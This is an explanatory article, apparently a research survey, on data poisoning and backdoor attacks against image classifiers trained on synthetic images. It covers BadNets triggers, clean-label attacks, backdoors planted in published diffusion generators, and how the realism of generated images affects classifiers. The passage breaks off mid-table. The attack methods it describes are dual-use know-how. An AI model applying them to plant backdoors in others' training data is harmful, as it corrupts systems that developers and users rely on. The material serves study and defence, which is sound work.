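# How realism of synthetic training images affects data poisoning attacks

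## What are data poisoning attacks, and how do synthetic images enter training sets?

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "stop sign" or "golf ball". Developers have traditionally trained classifiers on photographs and scans. Many now add synthetic images from generative models, because these cost less than collecting and labelling photographs and can fill out classes that have few photographs. An attacker can poison synthetic images just as well as photographs, and can also use a generative model to make the poisoned images. Whether such attacks work depends partly on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones, and in what respects.

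### How a few altered pictures change a classifier

A modern classifier is usually a neural network. It takes the pixel values of an image $x$ and outputs a probability for each class. In symbols it is a function $F_\Theta$, where $\Theta$ stands for the network's weights, often millions of adjustable numbers. Training starts from images $x_1, \dots, x_S$ with labels $z_1, \dots, z_S$ and searches for the weights that make the total error smallest:

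$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\big)$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the network gives the labelled class a low probability. After training, the developer checks accuracy on held-out images.

The loss contains no definition of a stop sign, so any pixel pattern that predicts the label lowers it, whether that pattern is a red octagon or a yellow sticker. If an attacker puts the same sticker on every poisoned image, the sticker almost always predicts the attacker's label. The sticker also looks much the same each time, while the signs vary with angle, light and distance, so the network can learn it from relatively few examples. Accuracy on ordinary images barely drops because they don't contain the sticker.

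Research on backdoor attacks, in which a chosen pattern, the trigger, makes a model give the attacker's label, began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers first added copies of handwritten digits to the training set, each with one bright pixel in the corner and a false label. For all 90 pairings of true and false digit, the network gave the false label to more than 99.9% of test images with the trigger, while its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some of the pattern detectors in the network's first layer appeared to respond only to the trigger.

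Their second experiment used 8,612 images of US traffic signs and three triggers about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower. The backdoored networks classed 90% to 94% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On clean signs, the network backdoored with the yellow square averaged 89.3% accuracy, against 90.0% for an honestly trained network. The bomb lowered accuracy by almost three points. The team then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Because a sticker might slightly confuse any classifier, they also tested the honest network on signs with the yellow square. Its accuracy was 82.0%, against 1.3% for a network backdoored to give any wrong label.

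The attacker in *BadNets* ran the whole training process for the customer. Most later work assumes a weaker attacker who can influence only some of the training images.

### Types of attack

The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning by the attacker's aim. An availability attack lowers overall accuracy until the model is useless. The simplest form, label flipping, adds examples with wrong labels, and it may take a large share of the training set to do much damage. Attacks that choose the poison by optimisation need less of it. As *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) recounts, Biggio and colleagues showed in 2012 that an attacker with a fraction of the data could badly degrade a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. In 2015 Mei and Zhu framed the choice of poison as a nested problem, in which the attacker looks for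 the examples that leave the largest validation error after the victim trains on them. Developers can usually detect an availability attack because routine tests show the fall in accuracy.

A targeted attack changes the model's answer on one or a few chosen test images and leaves its other answers alone, so the system seems to work for most users (*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, 2025). A 2018 method by Shafahi and colleagues exploits the network's features, the numbers its layers use to represent an image. For example, the attacker makes small changes to a picture of a dog until its features nearly match those of a particular picture of a fish. The altered picture still looks like a dog and keeps the label "dog". Training the network to call it a dog shifts the boundary between the two classes, which can cause the network to classify the fish as a dog.

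A backdoor attacker does not need to know the test image in advance, because adding the trigger to a new input is enough. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) cites a common benchmark in which attack results varied substantially with the victim's training procedure, network architecture and dataset, so a success rate from one setup may not carry over to another.

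Poisoning attacks also differ in how the poisoned images are labelled. *BadNets* used a dirty-label attack, in which an image of a stop sign with a sticker on it was labelled "speed limit". Anyone who compares the image with its label can see the mistake. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image keeps the label a person would give it. A clean-label backdoor therefore puts the trigger only on images of the target class, which is the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

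Clean-label attacks, which leave labels unchanged, are harder to carry out. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the difficulty to an early finding that pasting a fixed trigger on target-class images achieves little. The network can already recognise those images from their ordinary content, so the trigger adds almost nothing to the prediction. Early attackers therefore distorted the images as well, making their ordinary content hard to classify and the trigger the easiest thing left to learn. NIST notes that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images, but regards them as a more realistic threat because an attacker who can add images to a dataset may not control how they are labelled.

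Synthetic images push attackers further towards clean labels. A developer who asks a generator for "golf ball" labels the result "golf ball". *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) observes that an image that plainly showed something else would stand out.

### Measuring an attack

Researchers describe a backdoor attack with three numbers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the model labels correctly. The poison rate is the share of training images that are poisoned, which some papers report as a share of the whole training set and others as a share of one class.

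CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Suppose an attacker chooses "airplane" as the target class and puts a trigger on 50 airplane pictures. The poison rate is 0.1% of the whole training set but 1% of the airplane class. A clean-label backdoor with one target class can poison at most 10% of this training set, because it poisons only images from that class. The test set holds another 10,000 images, 1,000 per class. If the trained model labels 9,400 of them correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. To measure the attack, the researcher adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images that are not airplanes. If the model labels 8,100 of those "airplane", the attack success rate is 90%.

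Adding generated images to a training set lowers the poisoning rate if the number of poisoned images stays the same. Xiang and colleagues count poisoned images as a share of all target-class training images, both original and generated. If the developer in the example adds one generated picture for every photograph, the airplane class grows to 10,000 images, and the same 50 poisoned images make up 0.5% of the class and 0.05% of the whole set, half the previous rates.

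### How the generators work

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives a mixture of real images and the generator's output and estimates which are real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them, and after enough rounds the output can be very convincing. GANs produce images quickly, but they are hard to train and tend to miss part of the variety in the original data. A GAN trained on dogs might produce excellent pictures of a few breeds and few of any others.

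Latent diffusion models, which Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced, are the basis of the widely used Stable Diffusion. They have a compression stage and a generation stage. An encoder $\mathcal{E}$ shrinks an image $x$ to a smaller array $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the latent, and a decoder turns latents back into pixels. With a downsampling factor of 8, an image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64. Diffusion then takes place on that grid. During training the program mixes random noise $\epsilon$ into a latent, in an amount that depends on a step number $t$, and a second network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the noisy latent $z_t$ and a description $y$, such as a text prompt, by minimising

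$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, y)\|_2^2\,\right]$$

To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. The decoder converts the result into pixels.

Most of the bits in a digital image describe detail that people can barely perceive. Rombach and colleagues designed the encoder to discard this detail during compression so that the diffusion stage could mainly model content. Faint, fine-grained triggers consist of such detail. Lu and colleagues report that compression blurs or erases pixel-level triggers, and that denoising, which tends to produce smooth results, weakens whatever is left. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a generator to reproduce a trigger, but it also offers some hope that passing suspect images through a generator might remove the triggers.

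### How widely developers train on synthetic images

No survey appears to have measured what share of classifiers are trained on generated images, but there is good evidence from particular fields. In medicine, *Quality Assessment and Model Training Impact of Synthetic Images* (Folguera-Profitós, Ramiro-Pareta et al., 2026) found 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025 that trained diagnostic algorithms on synthetic images. Of these, 119 used GANs and 28 used diffusion models, which have become more common in recent years. Adding synthetic images to real ones raised classification accuracy by a median of 4.3%, while training on synthetic images alone generally gave worse results than training on real ones. The reviewers judged only 60 of the studies to have a low risk of bias, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

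Developers add synthetic images to training sets for various reasons. Some use diffusion models to generate extra images of rare classes, a practice that *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) describes as increasingly common. *SoK* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the use of generated images in place of private training data. Generated data can also be used to make classifiers more robust. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), it is used by all the top models on the RobustBench public leaderboard for resisting deliberately disturbed inputs. The top models on RobustBench's separate ranking for ordinary image corruption do not use it. In a related use, Waymo (2026) generates camera and laser-scanner data to prepare its self-driving software for tornadoes and stray elephants,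 though the company describes simulation rather than classifier training.

Synthetic images can also enter a training set by accident. The photo producer Robert Kneschke counted 313 million AI-generated images on Adobe Stock in April 2025, against 342 million others, according to PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Adobe disputes the percentage. *We Need Improved Data Curation and Attribution in AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) found that uploads of synthetic data of all types to Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, reached half of 2024's total volume in the first 24 days of 2025. Neither count shows who trained on the material, but a developer who gathers images from such sites may well collect generated ones too.

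### What the attacker controls

In the simplest case, there is no attacker. The developer chooses the generator, prompts and filters, and any harm comes from distribution shift, a difference between the statistics of the training images and those of the images the classifier is later used on. This case is the baseline for the others, because a classifier can perform badly on real photographs even when nobody has poisoned its training data.

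An attacker may instead alter images that the victim has generated, a case that Xiang and colleagues study. The victim enlarges a small set of photographs by generating several variants of each, and the attacker adds a trigger to some variants in the target class. The attacker chooses the trigger and the number of poisoned images, but doesn't change the labels or the original photographs. The attacker also has little control over what the images show, because they are variants of the victim's photographs.

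Attackers who generate poison images from scratch can choose everything each picture shows, including the viewpoint and background, and can use an object in the scene as the trigger instead of a pattern laid over it. They do not control the rest of the dataset, and they have to get their pictures into it, for example by posting them where the victim collects images. NIST notes that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used for training.

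Finally, the attacker may supply the generator. In the scheme that Lu and colleagues describe, the attacker trains or fine-tunes a diffusion model on images in which every target-class picture contains the trigger, then publishes the model. A developer downloads it, prompts it with each class's ordinary name and trains a classifier on the output. The labels are correct, and only the target-class images contain the trigger. The attacker controls the generator's weights but never handles the victim's data, and cannot decide how many images the developer generates or how many photographs the developer adds to them. Gu and colleagues warned in 2017 about classifiers downloaded from public collections, and this scheme extends the same risk to downloaded generators that produce a classifier's training images.

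These are laboratory scenarios so far. The real-world poisoning cases that NIST lists involve Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, and none of these is an image classifier.

### Why realism could help or hinder an attacker

Poisoned images have to get past whoever checks the dataset. A reviewer may notice a generated car with a melted wheel, so a more realistic image should have a better chance of staying in. But the classifier also learns from the rest of the image, not just the trigger. If generated airplanes look real, it can learn the class from their wings and fuselages, and the trigger contributes little. Clean-label attackers face the same difficulty with photographs. If the images are less realistic, the trigger might be the most reliable clue to the class.

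Less realistic images could hide poison better than realistic ones if Xiang and colleagues are right that the unavoidable flaws in generated images make triggers harder to spot. Synthetic images can also be realistic in some ways but not others. Each image in a set may pass for a photograph while the set as a whole is far too uniform, and an image with flawless textures may have shadows that fall in two directions.

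## In what ways do generated images differ from real ones, and what does that do to a classifier?

The realism of a generated image set has at least three aspects. Sample realism is how well a single generated image could pass for a real one. Distribution realism is how closely the whole set matches the variety and proportions of real images. Global structural consistency is whether the layout, number of parts, perspective, shadows and scale within an image fit together as they would in a real scene. A generator can do well on one of these and badly on another.

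Variety and fine detail seem to matter most in images used to train a classifier. Generators now produce more convincing individual images, but their output has become less useful as training data.

### Measuring a whole set of images

Nobody can judge distribution realism from one picture, so researchers compare statistics of whole sets. The most widely used measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding the Interplay of Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Internet*, describe the calculation. A researcher runs Inception, an existing image classifier, on both sets and records its features for each picture. FID then compares the mean $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those features in the real set ($r$) and the generated set ($g$):

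$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2\sqrt{\Sigma_r \Sigma_g}\right)$$

A lower FID means the generated images match the real ones more closely. The first term of FID grows when the average generated image differs from the average real one. The second grows when the features vary by different amounts in the two sets, or vary together in different ways.

Two sets of images can differ even when the FID between them is zero. With a single feature, the formula reduces to $(\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature equals −1 in four photographs and +1 in four others, while a generator produces one image with the value −2, six with 0 and one with 2. Both sets have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the FID is zero, yet no generated image shares a value with any photograph.

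FID also folds different faults into one number. A generator that draws every breed of dog slightly wrong can get the same score as one that draws a single breed perfectly. In 2020 Naeem and colleagues proposed a pair of measures, density and coverage, that separate the two cases. Around each real image $x_i$, the researcher marks out a neighbourhood $B_i$ that reaches as far as the $k$-th nearest other real image. With $N$ real images and $M$ generated images $y_j$,

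$$\text{density} = \frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_j \in B_i], \qquad \text{coverage} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{some } y_j \in B_i]$$

Density counts how many real neighbourhoods the average generated image falls into, and it can exceed 1. Coverage is the share of real images that have at least one generated image nearby.

For example, a single feature might place two close-ups of dogs' heads at 0 and 1 and two photographs of running dogs at 10 and 11. With $k = 1$, each photograph's neighbourhood extends one unit in both directions. If a generator makes four head shots, all at 0.5, each lies in both head neighbourhoods and neither running neighbourhood, so the density is 8/4 = 2 and the coverage is 50%. A second generator makes images at 0.5, 1.8, 5 and 10.5. The image at 5 resembles no photograph, and the density falls to 1.25, but every photograph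 has a generated image in its neighbourhood, so the coverage is 100%. A third generator puts all its images at 5 and scores zero on both measures. High density with low coverage therefore means that a generator repeats a few typical pictures, while low values of both mean that its output lies far from the real images.

### Newer generators, worse training data

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested whether better-looking images make better training sets. They used 13 open text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. Each model generated 100,000 images, 500 for each of 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a ResNet-50 classifier from scratch on each synthetic set and tested it on 50 real ImageNet photographs per class. For comparison, they trained the same network on 100,000 real photographs.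 The table gives the results when the prompt was only the class name.

| Training images | Released | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% |
| SDXL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 10.3% | 99.2% |
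| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo | 2024 | 15.0% | 97.6% |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Flux-schnell | 2024 | 16.1% | 94.4% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The oldest generator produced the best training set and the newest produced the worst, but the decline between them was uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than both of the standard 2023 models, and some of the lowest scores came from "turbo" versions, which make an image in four steps instead of 50. Release date is a rough proxy for the changes developers made between models.

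The right-hand column shows that the classifiers did learn. The network trained on Qwen-Image output correctly labelled nearly all new Qwen-Image pictures but only about one photograph in ten. The classes in its training set were very easy to tell apart, and the boundaries it learned between them did not hold for photographs. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also ran the reverse test and found that classifiers trained on photographs recognised generated images comparatively well. So a typical generated goldfish is recognisable as a goldfish, but a training set of generated goldfish does not prepare a network for the range of real ones.

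Density and coverage support this account. The team computed them on features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and found that accuracy on photographs rose as coverage rose and density fell. Many of the weak training sets had high density, which suggests that the generator repeated a narrow range of pictures. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored low on both, a sign that their images had shifted away from photographs. In the samples, newer models tend to put the object in the centre of the frame, in full view, with a plain or blurred background. SDXL often produces images that look like art when the prompt does not ask for a photograph.

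Coverage and accuracy both rose when the researchers used longer prompts, which a language model wrote by describing each real training photograph in two or three sentences. The gains were largest for the generators that had done badly with class names. Reusing each caption for five images did more harm to the generators that did well with these captions, which again suggests that a lack of variety is the problem. But a developer who already has a photograph to describe for every image has less need of synthetic data, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues treat this as a best case rather than a practical method.

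When the prompts were only class names, the generators that scored higher on tests of prompt following produced worse training data. One plausible reason is that a model tuned to follow prompts closely generates only the most typical goldfish for "goldfish". An older model follows the prompt less closely, and its mistakes add some of the variety that photographs have.

The decline also appeared in object detection, where a network draws a box around each object. The generators supply no boxes, so the team used the same automatic tool to label both the photographs and the generated images. Detectors trained on photographs reached an average precision of 20.2, a score that rewards finding objects and placing boxes tightly. The score was 11.9 with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 11.0 with Stable Diffusion 3.0, 6.5 with Flux-dev, 6.1 with Lumina and 3.1 with Qwen-Image. The detectors started from a network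 already trained on ImageNet photographs, but this did not make up for the synthetic data. In segmentation, where a network marks the exact pixels of an object, the Dice score fell from 84.6 with photographs to 62.6 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 19.8 with Qwen-Image. The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, divided by the sum of the two areas.

This training used only synthetic images for all of these networks, whereas most developers mix them with photographs. The study also leaves out closed commercial generators and any generator released after August 2025, so it cannot show whether the decline has continued.

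### Texture and fine detail

Adamkiewicz and colleagues removed some features from the images and measured how the gap between synthetic and real training data changed, to find out which features caused it. If bad texture causes the gap, removing texture should shrink it.

For the structure test, they converted every image, real and synthetic, into a depth map, which records how far each point is from the camera and contains no colour or surface pattern. They then trained and tested ResNet-50 on these maps. For the texture test, they used BagNet, a classifier that combines evidence from patches of 9 by 9 pixels but ignores how the patches fit together, so it can recognise fur or scales but not the outline of a dog.

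The gap was much smaller for depth maps than for ordinary images, and much larger for the small patches. This held for all the generators and for both kinds of prompt. Detailed captions improved the depth-map results but made almost no difference to the patch results, so the texture problem does not seem to come from how people write prompts.

Frequency filters are another way to separate coarse content from fine detail. A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes, such as a sky that lightens towards the horizon. A high-pass filter keeps changes over a pixel or two, such as individual hairs. The gap between classifiers trained on generated images and those trained on real ones was about the same on low-pass images as on unfiltered images, but larger on high-pass images.

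The paper seems to describe these filters the wrong way round. In its description, the high-pass images keep frequencies up to 0.2 of the Nyquist frequency, which is the finest pattern a pixel grid can hold, and the low-pass images keep those above 0.8. Elsewhere the paper uses both terms in their ordinary sense, and its other results fit only that reading. It is unclear whether the high-pass images contained everything above 0.2 or only the band above 0.8, which affects how fine the damaged detail is but not the direction of the result.

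Some of the damage comes from the compression stage of latent diffusion models. Adamkiewicz and colleagues isolated this stage by passing real photographs through the encoder and decoder of three generators, with no diffusion in between. They trained classifiers on the reconstructed photographs and tested them on untouched ones.

| Training photographs | Unfiltered | High frequencies only | Low frequencies only |
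|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 73.0% | 51.6% | 64.5% |
| Through Stable Diffusion 1.5's compressor | 70.5% | 37.6% | 63.1% |
| Through SDXL's compressor | 69.7% | 37.1% | 62.8% |
| Through Flux's compressor | 70.6% | 37.7% | 63.4% |

Compression alone lowered high-frequency accuracy by about 14 points and low-frequency accuracy by less than two. It therefore explains much of the loss of fine detail, which faint triggers also depend on. But it does not explain why newer generators make worse training data, because the three compressors did nearly equal harm and a classifier given whole images lost only about three points.

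An earlier paper, *Will Large-scale Generative Models Corrupt Future Datasets?* (Hataya, Bao and Arai, 2022), compared the average frequency spectra of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 1,000 Stable Diffusion images and found that they overlapped heavily at all frequencies. This is compatible with the results above because a spectrum shows only how much fine detail an image contains. Generated fur can have the right amount of detail and still lack the patterns that distinguish one animal's coat from another's.

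### Perspective, shadows and part counts

The depth-map results show that generated shapes are good enough to tell classes apart, but not that the scenes are possible. The depth map of a pair of trousers with three legs still looks more like trousers than like anything else, so a network would probably label it correctly.

Photographs follow the rules of perspective automatically, but nothing forces generated images to do so. *Enhancing Diffusion Models with 3D Perspective Geometry Constraints* (2023) starts from the pinhole camera, which maps a point $(X, Y, Z)$ in space to the point $(fX/Z, fY/Z)$ in the image, where $f$ is the focal length. As a straight line runs away from the camera in the direction $(D_x, D_y, D_z)$, its image approaches the point $(fD_x/D_z, fD_y/D_z)$. This point doesn't depend on where the line starts, so the images of all lines with the same direction meet at one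 vanishing point. The paper points out that most training losses are designed to improve image quality or agreement with the prompt and don't account for perspective, shadows and lighting.

Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, looked for geometric errors in images from four generators of the time, including SDXL. They first trained an ordinary classifier to detect generated images from their pixels, and kept for their main test only the images that it misclassified or had difficulty with. They then trained three more classifiers without any pixel data, one on the directions of perspective across the image, one on the straight lines, and one on the outlines of objects and their shadows. These separated real from generated images with scores between 0.72 and 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result shows a consistent difference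 in geometry, but not that every difference is an error. If a generator produced certain camera angles more often, the classifiers could detect that too. Later evidence suggests that real errors persist. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that parallel lines in generated buildings frequently fail to meet at a single point, even in images from state-of-the-art models.

The number of parts in a generated object is easier to check. In *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained latent diffusion models on 5,050 photographs of hands, all showing five fingers. Between 11% and 16% of the generated hands were clear enough to count and had the wrong number of fingers. The rate of wrong counts was 5% to 10% for simpler scenes of mugs, apples and clocks, and below 4% for plain geometric shapes.

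The same experiments show a weakness of FID. When the researchers raised the number of denoising steps from 25 to 100 with one common method, blurred and deformed hands fell from 18.1% of the output to 10.6%, while wrong finger counts rose from 13.0% to 14.6%. FID closely tracked the rate of blurred and deformed hands but had no stable relation to the rate of wrong finger counts. The researchers also trained a model to generate each hand together with its outline. Wrong finger counts fell at every setting, from 16.0% to 9.7% in the best case, but FID got worse, rising from 23.4 to 32.1. A developer choosing between the two models by FID would therefore pick the one that more often gets the number of fingers wrong.

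Newer generators make fewer of these mistakes. For *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026), Li, Shi and colleagues wrote 500 demanding prompts about gestures, physical contact and whole-body poses. A vision-language model, which agreed with human judges in 82% of cases, found anatomical errors in 87.3% of the images from SDXL and 41.7% of those from FLUX.1-dev, a newer model. But in the study by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, a classifier trained on SDXL images reached 30.5% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for one trained on Flux-dev images. This is one pair of generators on two different tasks, but it shows that better anatomy does not guarantee better training data. Among commercial systems, *SalArt-VQA* (2026) found the fewest conspicuous structural defects in images from Google's Imagen 4, while the defects it collected from Midjourney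 were mostly in hands and limbs.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *TerraVis*, ran the broadest recent test. They defined 18 kinds of violation, including malformed objects, impossible anatomy, physically impossible contact and wrong scale. They then used a language model to check for each kind in images from two commercial generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT Image 1.5, and three open ones, FLUX.2-dev, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Each image's score is $S = \exp[-(N_{\text{maj}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{min}})]$, where $N_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of violations in central objects and $N_{\text{min}}$ the number in the background. An image with no violations scores 1, and a single major violation lowers the score to 0.37.

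On the larger of the two prompt collections, these scores had a correlation of 0.43 with human ratings, compared with 0.37 for the best existing measure and 0.02 for a widely used measure of visual appeal. FLUX.2-dev ranked first for consistency on that collection, ahead of both commercial models. The researchers suspect that this is because it drew simpler scenes with less in them to go wrong. If so, a generator can gain structural consistency by giving up the variety that a training set needs.

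Automatic scores of this kind deserve some caution, especially for shadows. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (2026) tested whether vision-language models could tell if a shadow was physically valid. GPT-5 was right 54.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 52.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Most models could notice a missing shadow but not a misplaced one. They answered that the shadow was consistent whatever the picture showed, even when the researchers had mirrored it to point the wrong way.

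### Why the parts fit locally but not globally

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) offer an explanation for the extra legs and fingers in generated images. They start by asking why diffusion models produce new images, when a model that met its training objective perfectly could only reproduce its training images.

At each step of generation, the network estimates the direction in which to move the noisy image $x$. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the best possible estimate is

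$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i - x\right)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a clean image, and the weight $w_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ was training image $x_i$ before noise was added. Each training image pulls $x$ towards itself in proportion to its weight. As $x$ moves closer to one training image, that image's weight and pull grow, until $x$ becomes a copy of it.

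Real models make new images because their networks cannot compute this formula. A convolutional network calculates the change at each pixel from a small surrounding patch, using the same rule everywhere in the image. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate available under those two limits. Their formula has the same form, but each pixel has its own weights, which depend on how well the patch around it matches patches from anywhere in the training images. Two distant pixels can therefore move towards different training images, which produces a mosaic of patches that fit their neighbours but are not coordinated across the whole image.

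The simplest example has a training set of two pictures, one all black and one all white, and patches of 3 by 3 pixels. The perfect model could produce only those two pictures. The local model produces a huge number of black-and-white patterns, where each pixel matches the majority colour of the patch around it. Every patch is acceptable by itself, but hardly any of the patterns resemble either training picture as a whole.

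The researchers measured the patches that trained networks use and found that they shrink during generation. Early steps draw on a wide area and settle the rough layout. In late steps, each pixel depends on a region less than about five pixels across, so part of a shirt can become a sleeve even if the shirt already has two. Given the same starting noise, the formula reproduced the output of trained networks with a median $r^2$ of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best network on each of four datasets, where 1 is a perfect match. It also predicted specific images of trousers with three legs.

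The theory covers small convolutional networks that produce tiny images. Most current generators also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence each other directly. For one small model with attention, the formula still reached a median $r^2$ of 0.77, against 0.48 for the perfect memorising model. The attention layers often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) builds on this account, but Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of attention to future work. The falling error rates in newer generators are consistent with the idea that it helps when distant parts of an image can influence each other.

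### Harm without an attacker

Some researchers use "poisoning" to describe damage to a model from ordinary generated images that nobody chose or optimised to cause harm. Without an attacker, this is distribution shift. To separate its effect from that of an attack, a researcher has to compare poisoned synthetic images with clean images from the same generator, not with photographs.

Hataya and colleagues measured how much damage generated training images do to a classifier. They used Stable Diffusion to make 1,400 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, from prompts such as "A photo of African elephant". Most looked natural at first glance, though one elephant had two trunks. They then replaced part of ImageNet's training set with these images. As a control, they replaced the same share with photographs from WebVision, a collection of Google and Flickr search results for the class names.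 The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50 on ImageNet's own test photographs.

| Share of ImageNet replaced | With generated images | With other photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 75.7% | 75.7% |
| 20% | 74.5% | 75.1% |
| 40% | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| 80% | 65.3% | 68.3% |
| 100% | 15.7% | 61.3% |

As long as some of the original photographs remained, the damage was modest, and much of it was not caused by generation. Replacing 80% of the originals lowered accuracy by 10.4 points with generated images and by 7.4 points with WebVision photographs, so faults in the generated images account for about three points. The difference was much larger when no original photographs remained. The 15.7% is not comparable with the 45.5% that Adamkiewicz and colleagues obtained from Stable Diffusion 1.5, because their test had 200 classes instead of 1,000 and they used different generation settings.

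Lack of variety again looks like the main cause. Hataya and colleagues measured precision (the share of generated images that fall in the region occupied by real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall in the region occupied by generated ones). The generated images had higher precision than ImageNet's own training photographs, 0.84 against 0.76, but far lower recall, 0.34 against 0.79. More elaborate prompts raised recall only to 0.45 and accuracy from 15.7% to 18.6%. Some errors came from ambiguous prompts. "Titi" is a monkey in ImageNet but also the name of people, plants and places, and the generator produced images of all of them.

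Replacing photographs with generated images is a harsher test than adding generated images to them. When the team kept all of ImageNet and added generated images equal to 20%, 40% or 80% of its size, accuracy was 75.7%, 74.9% and 75.0%, close to the original 75.7%. When they started with only 5% of ImageNet, replacing the missing photographs with generated images raised accuracy from 44.7% to 52.1%, while using WebVision photographs instead raised it to 61.4%. Generated images thus help most when real ones are scarce. They also make up most of the training set in that case, which would give a poisoner the most synthetic material to work with.

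Synthetic training data harms generators more than classifiers, because each generator's faults carry over to the next. Martínez and colleagues trained a series of nine small diffusion models, each entirely on the previous one's output. On handwritten digits, the outcome depended on guidance, a setting that controls how strictly the model keeps to the requested class. Strong guidance preserved sample realism, keeping the digits legible through all nine generations, but reduced distribution realism by making them increasingly alike. With no guidance, the digits stayed varied but gradually lost their shapes.

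Bohacek and Farid (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, found faster damage in a larger model. They retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 900 faces it had generated, used the retrained model to make 900 more, and repeated the cycle five times. After a slight improvement in the first round, the faces became badly distorted, and by the fifth round the model had collapsed. It collapsed even when only 3.3% of the faces in each round were generated and the rest were photographs. Retraining on photographs alone did no harm. Neither matching the colours of the generated faces to real ones nor removing the worst images prevented the collapse.

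The damage spread to prompts unrelated to the retraining, such as one about a dog walker in a field of sunflowers. When Bohacek and Farid retrained a damaged model on photographs for five more rounds, its FID returned to the original level, but some faces were still visibly distorted. They call the process "self-poisoning" but note that the captions matched the images, unlike those in many deliberate attacks. Their retraining sets were very small, so the 3.3% figure may not apply to a generator trained on billions of pictures.

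*Synthetic Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested networks that outline brain tumours on MRI scans. Despite the title, the study involves no attacker. The team used a GAN to produce 150 synthetic scans, trained networks on different mixes of synthetic and real scans, and tested them on real scans using the Dice score, which ranges from 0 to 1.

| Synthetic share of training scans | Mean Dice score | Standard deviation |
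|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.894 | 0.124 |
| 17% | 0.865 | 0.207 |
| 33% | 0.894 | 0.072 |
| 50% | 0.857 | 0.158 |
| 67% | 0.815 | 0.246 |
| 83% | 0.747 | 0.265 |

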